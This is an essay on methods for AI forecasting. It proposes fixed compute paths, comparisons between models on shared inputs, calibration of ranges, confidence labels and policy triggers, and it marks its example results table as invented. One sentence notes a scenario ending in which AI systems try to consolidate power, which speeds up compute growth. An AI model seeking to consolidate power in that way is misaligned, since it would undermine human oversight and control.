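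This set of five scenarios works for workshops, but modellers can't run it because none of the scenarios gives a figure for compute, which is one of eight topics under capability. The slowest scenario, "Slow Burn", for example, doesn't specify how many chips there are.

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, presents five scenarios as year-by-year stories with alternative endings. The starting growth rate of the largest training run ranges from 2.5-fold a year in "The Plateau" to 3.5-fold in "Take-off", and growth slows over time in all five.

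Even the fastest of these rates is below the four- to sixfold annual growth since 2010 that Sarma and colleagues cite. The lower rates are defensible, however, because fourfold annual growth from the think tank's starting point, a run of 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024, would produce a run in 2030 about 19 times as large as Epoch AI considers feasible by then.

The figures have a different weakness in that they depend on the plot. In one ending, compute grows faster in 2031 and 2032 because AI systems are trying to consolidate their power. A modeller who used that path as an input would already be assuming part of the answer. Climate researchers avoided this by separating the concentration pathways from the social stories, and AI forecasters need to do the same. Two or three compute paths, each combined with a few policies such as no new rules, a compulsory wait between model generations or an international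 limit on training, would be enough to start with.

Neither group gives probabilities, and readers should not infer any from the number of scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations began with nine yes-or-no questions, which have 512 possible combinations of answers, and discarded most of them as inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It left out futures in which anyone can download powerful models and no large-scale misuse follows, because it considered them plausible but less useful to policymakers.

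Users are already choosing among the scenarios. The UK's health department kept only the three with advanced AI and assumed high capability. This is a sensible way to find out where the health service would come under strain. But a plan tested only against those three could still fail if the department bought AI systems that performed worse than promised.

Stories take a lot of work to produce. The UK team had at least nine members, held workshops with 13 departments and bodies, and consulted 16 outside experts. The Centre for Future Generations took about eight months and consulted 20 experts. Agreeing on a few compute paths would take much less work and would be more useful to modellers than another set of stories.

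### Three models on the same inputs

Each team chooses its own compute path, estimate of algorithmic progress and milestone, so when two forecasts differ by five years, it is hard to tell which choice caused the difference. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent researchers reproduce the leading models, build alternatives with a different structure and publish the assumptions of each side by side. Running several models on identical inputs, as CMIP does, would also directly test how much the choice of model affects the forecast.

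A first exercise could compare Epoch AI's GATE, the AI Futures Model and METR's simpler model. Each team could forecast the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at the end of 2028. All three would use the same list of tasks, weighted by the hours that researchers spent on each in 2026. Without a fixed list, the forecasts might differ only because the teams define "AI research" differently.

The two compute paths could come from the Plateau and Take-off scenarios, without their storylines. The think tank slows growth by a factor of 0.7 a year in Plateau and 0.9 in Take-off. If that factor applies to the number of doublings each year, compute grows about 5-fold in two years and 13-fold in five on the slow path, and about 11-fold in two years and 170-fold in five on the fast one.

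Each team would have to adapt its model:

- GATE normally calculates investment itself, so Epoch AI would have to impose the compute path. It would also need automation thresholds for AI research, because GATE's thresholds cover all work, and it would have to draw inputs at random to get a range.
- The AI Futures Project would have to translate its milestones, such as the Automated Coder, into a share of tasks.
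- METR's model already calculates a share, but it would need the common task list.

The table shows what the medians might look like. The numbers are invented.

| Model | Slow compute path | Fast compute path |
|---|---|---|
| GATE | 40% | 50% |
| METR's simpler model | 60% | 70% |
| AI Futures Model | 75% | 95% |

Analysis of variance, the method Yip and colleagues used for climate models, attributes 84% of the variance in these six numbers to the choice of model, 14% to the compute path and 2% to the interaction between them. An official who wants to know whether slower compute growth would delay automation could see that it lowers the share by 10 to 20 percentage points, but that the difference between models is much larger. The interaction arises because the AI Futures Model responds twice as strongly to compute as the other two in this example.

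In a second round, the teams would look for the cause of their disagreement. All three would rerun their models with the same rate of algorithmic progress, which each now handles differently. If the gap between the models shrank from 45 points to 15 on the fast path, that one input would have caused most of the gap, and evidence about algorithms would be more useful than a fourth model. If the gap stayed at 45 points, the teams would need to compare their equations.

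The compute path would probably matter more in a forecast for 2031, because the paths differ only about 2-fold after two years but 13-fold after five. Scenarios also matter more over time in climate projections. But a share can't exceed 100%, so the models could converge by 2031 just because they had all reached that limit. For longer forecasts, the teams should agree on a harder list of tasks.

This work doesn't need a supercomputer and would probably take each team weeks, whereas the sixth round of CMIP took five years. Three models are too few for a reliable variance split, and these three share data and some assumptions. The teams should publish the split with a complete list of the inputs they held fixed.

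An organisation that builds none of the models should run the exercise. Sarma and colleagues want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, which rules out the AI companies.

### Modules that others can replace

US agencies moved from three complete models to a single chain of modules so that specialists could improve one module at a time. GATE is also modular. But when METR's Thomas Kwa disagreed with how the AI Futures Model handles time horizons, he built another model instead of replacing that part. AI forecasters have no common format for using one team's estimate of algorithmic progress in another team's estimate of automation.

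The teams would first have to agree on what passes between modules. Effective compute, for example, depends on the starting date and on which test they use to measure efficiency. Karen Fisher-Vanden's objection to the US design, that separate modules handle feedbacks badly, would also apply. This is a bigger problem for AI, where automation can speed up research within months. If modules exchanged results only once per run, the models would miss that effect.

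A partial split looks better, and it could put compute supply in one module, economic output in another, and algorithms and automation together in a third. The economic module would fill the largest gap, since neither the AI Futures Model nor METR's model has one. Sarma and colleagues point out that computer scientists dominate the field and are poorly equipped to predict how fast businesses will adopt AI.

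Modules should still come after the comparison exercise. They need shared code and someone to maintain it. The US redesign also took almost seven years from the National Academies' report to published estimates, partly because of politics. A project on that schedule would finish long after most current forecasts had been proved right or wrong.

### Checking ranges against the record

The AI Futures Project grades its old scenario against events, which few climate economists have done with their damage estimates. But the grading mostly measures whether progress was faster or slower than the scenario. A forecaster who gives 90% ranges also needs to know whether about 90% of outcomes fall inside them.

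Kwa doubts that his model can be tested on past data, but forecasters could still test it on future data. Each quarter, a team could archive its model and publish 90% ranges for 20 quantities it could measure within six to 24 months, such as revenue, spending on chips, scores on tests that companies cannot train on, and the share of code that AI writes. If the ranges were well calibrated and the questions independent, five or more misses would happen only about 4% of the time.

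In practice the questions would be related, and a single unexpected acceleration, such as the one in 2026, could push many results out of their ranges at once. One bad quarter would therefore be weaker evidence than the calculation suggests, but several quarters with misses in the same direction would be strong evidence that the ranges were too narrow.

This practice requires few resources, and a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015 showed that something like it works. The tournament identified people and methods that did much better than simple baselines. For AI, the main obstacle is access to data. AI companies own the data on some of the best indicators of automated research, such as how many experiments AI agents run and how often they fail. Sarma and colleagues suggest that companies start recording these indicators now in a standard format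 that they could later share with regulators.

### Likelihood and confidence

A forecaster who says "2028, with a 90% range of 2027 to 2040" has given a likelihood, but readers also need to know how good the evidence is. The IPCC reports the two separately. AI forecasters usually combine them, for example by widening a range by hand to allow for flaws in the model. METR came closer to the IPCC's practice when it marked time horizons above 16 hours as unreliable instead of only giving them longer error bars.

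The ratings by Sarma and colleagues are a useful start because they concern the quality of a signal, not its accuracy for any date. However, their high rating for the general shift towards earlier dates is too generous, and medium would be easier to defend. They gave the high rating because surveys, prediction markets and models all moved the same way, but they also warn that forecasters share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors.

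The Government Office for Science gives no likelihoods for its scenarios, but it uses words such as "likely" and "expected" throughout its findings without saying what probabilities they stand for. Readers interpret "likely" very differently, so printing a probability beside each such word would help.

AI forecasters could add a short line to each result, such as "median 2028; low confidence, because the link from compute to automation relies on guesses". If a forecaster can't say why 2028 is a better median than 2031, it would be more honest to say that the median lies somewhere between them. These changes take very little effort and make it harder for a journalist to quote the date without mentioning the uncertainty.

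### Retiring outdated scenarios

Climate researchers took about six years after prominent criticism to replace their highest emissions scenario. AI scenarios become outdated faster. The UK built its previous AI scenarios in 2023, published them in April 2025 and replaced them in June 2026.

In the new set's slowest trajectory, AI systems in 2030 can complete software and cybersecurity tasks that would take an experienced person days. Five months after the set was published, METR reported time horizons of about a working week. That figure is for self-contained tasks at 50% reliability, so the scenario as a whole could still come true, but one of its features for 2030 had nearly arrived in 2026.

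The Plateau scenario has proved less accurate. In it, Özcan and colleagues describe progress levelling off by late 2026 because companies lack good data and investors have lost interest, but progress had sped up by then.

Forecasters should drop that outdated path but still treat slow progress as possible. Sarma and colleagues list things that could still cause a long slowdown, including a chip shortage, tighter credit, a public backlash and regulation. A new slow path would start from today's AI capabilities, with progress slowing later.

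The simplest rule would be to review the numbers every six months and the stories every two years. A team would withdraw any path that recent data had ruled out, explain why, and keep the old version public so that others could score it. Another reason to keep the numbers and stories separate is that updating a table of compute growth takes days, while rewriting five stories with a dozen departments takes months.

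### Triggers from a failure point

The UK guidance advises officials to consider how they would know which future they were moving towards and where their plans would fail. It also recommends "backcasting", or choosing a desirable future and working out the steps that lead to it. Decision scaling instead starts with the point at which an existing arrangement stops working.

Suppose, for example, that a government laboratory tests new AI systems before their release by comparing their work with that of its own experts. It has one month for each test, so the comparison fails once AI systems can do tasks that take an expert longer than a month, or 167 working hours. A new testing method would take a year to develop, so the laboratory must start developing one a year before time horizons reach 167 hours.

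| Time horizon doubles every | Growth in one year | Start work at a time horizon of |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 10-fold | 17 hours |
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 51 hours |

With time horizons at about 40 hours, the laboratory is already late if the recent pace continues, but has a few months left if growth returns to the older pace. It only needs to know which pace is more likely over the next year, not when AI will match people at everything. Starting too late would be much worse than starting a few months early, so it should start now.

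Both triggers are above METR's 16-hour limit, so a real agency would first need a better measure, and developing it would be the main cost. Sarma and colleagues recommend long-term public funding for independent evaluators, who would continually refresh their tests and keep them secret from developers.

They also propose their own triggers, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks without help, or automating more than half of AI research. When AI crossed such a line, officials would have to revise any plan that assumed slow progress. But they advise against "trip wires" that set off a policy automatically. AI systems have passed professional exams and reached the limits of difficult tests without much change in policy, partly because people argue about what a threshold means once AI has crossed it.

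A trigger that starts preparation avoids much of this difficulty. The laboratory commits only to developing a new method, and it can stop that work if progress slows. Stricter measures, such as blocking a release, would still need a decision at the time.

The right indicator depends on the policy. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on what AI systems can do, even before release, and would base help for workers on observed job losses and wages. They add that governments must set up unemployment insurance and retraining in advance, because the laws and budgets take years.

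### Does the mathematics add anything?

In *Scribble-based forecasting and AI 2027*, the pseudonymous blogger dynomight began with technical questions about the AI 2027 model, such as which accelerating curve is best, and then asked how much the mathematics adds. The classic way to forecast, in dynomight's words, is to "think hard" and then "make up some numbers", and if a model's inputs are also made up, a forecaster might as well make up the answer.

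The history of these models partly supports the objection. One assumed curve largely determined the AI 2027 model's date, and Lifland adjusted the later model's median by hand. He also guessed that a more rigorous version of the AI 2027 model would have taken much longer and reached similar conclusions. An elaborate model can even mislead readers who take the number of equations as a sign of accuracy.

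Critics could find the curve's influence only because the AI Futures Project had published the model. The project could also trace most of its later revision to particular corrections. If Lifland had only written down a date, critics could have disagreed with it, but nobody could have traced the disagreement to one assumption.

A model also does arithmetic that people do badly, such as combining three uncertain growth rates over five years. An official can't learn from a forecast date alone how much would change if compute grew half as fast. A forecaster could estimate that by judgement too, but giving consistent answers for every policy would require something close to a model.

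None of this shows that models forecast better than informed judgement. In 2026 the AI Futures Model and Ajeya Cotra's January forecast both badly underestimated the pace of progress.

The comparison exercise could test the two methods against each other with little extra work. Before the teams ran their models, a panel of experts would write down the share of AI research tasks they expected AI to do on each compute path. Their answers would become a fourth row in the table. At the end of 2028, forecasters could check which row was closest for the path that compute had followed. If the panel was closest, and was also consistently more accurate than the models on the quarterly questions, forecasters should use models to explain and compare their assumptions, and take the dates from the panel.
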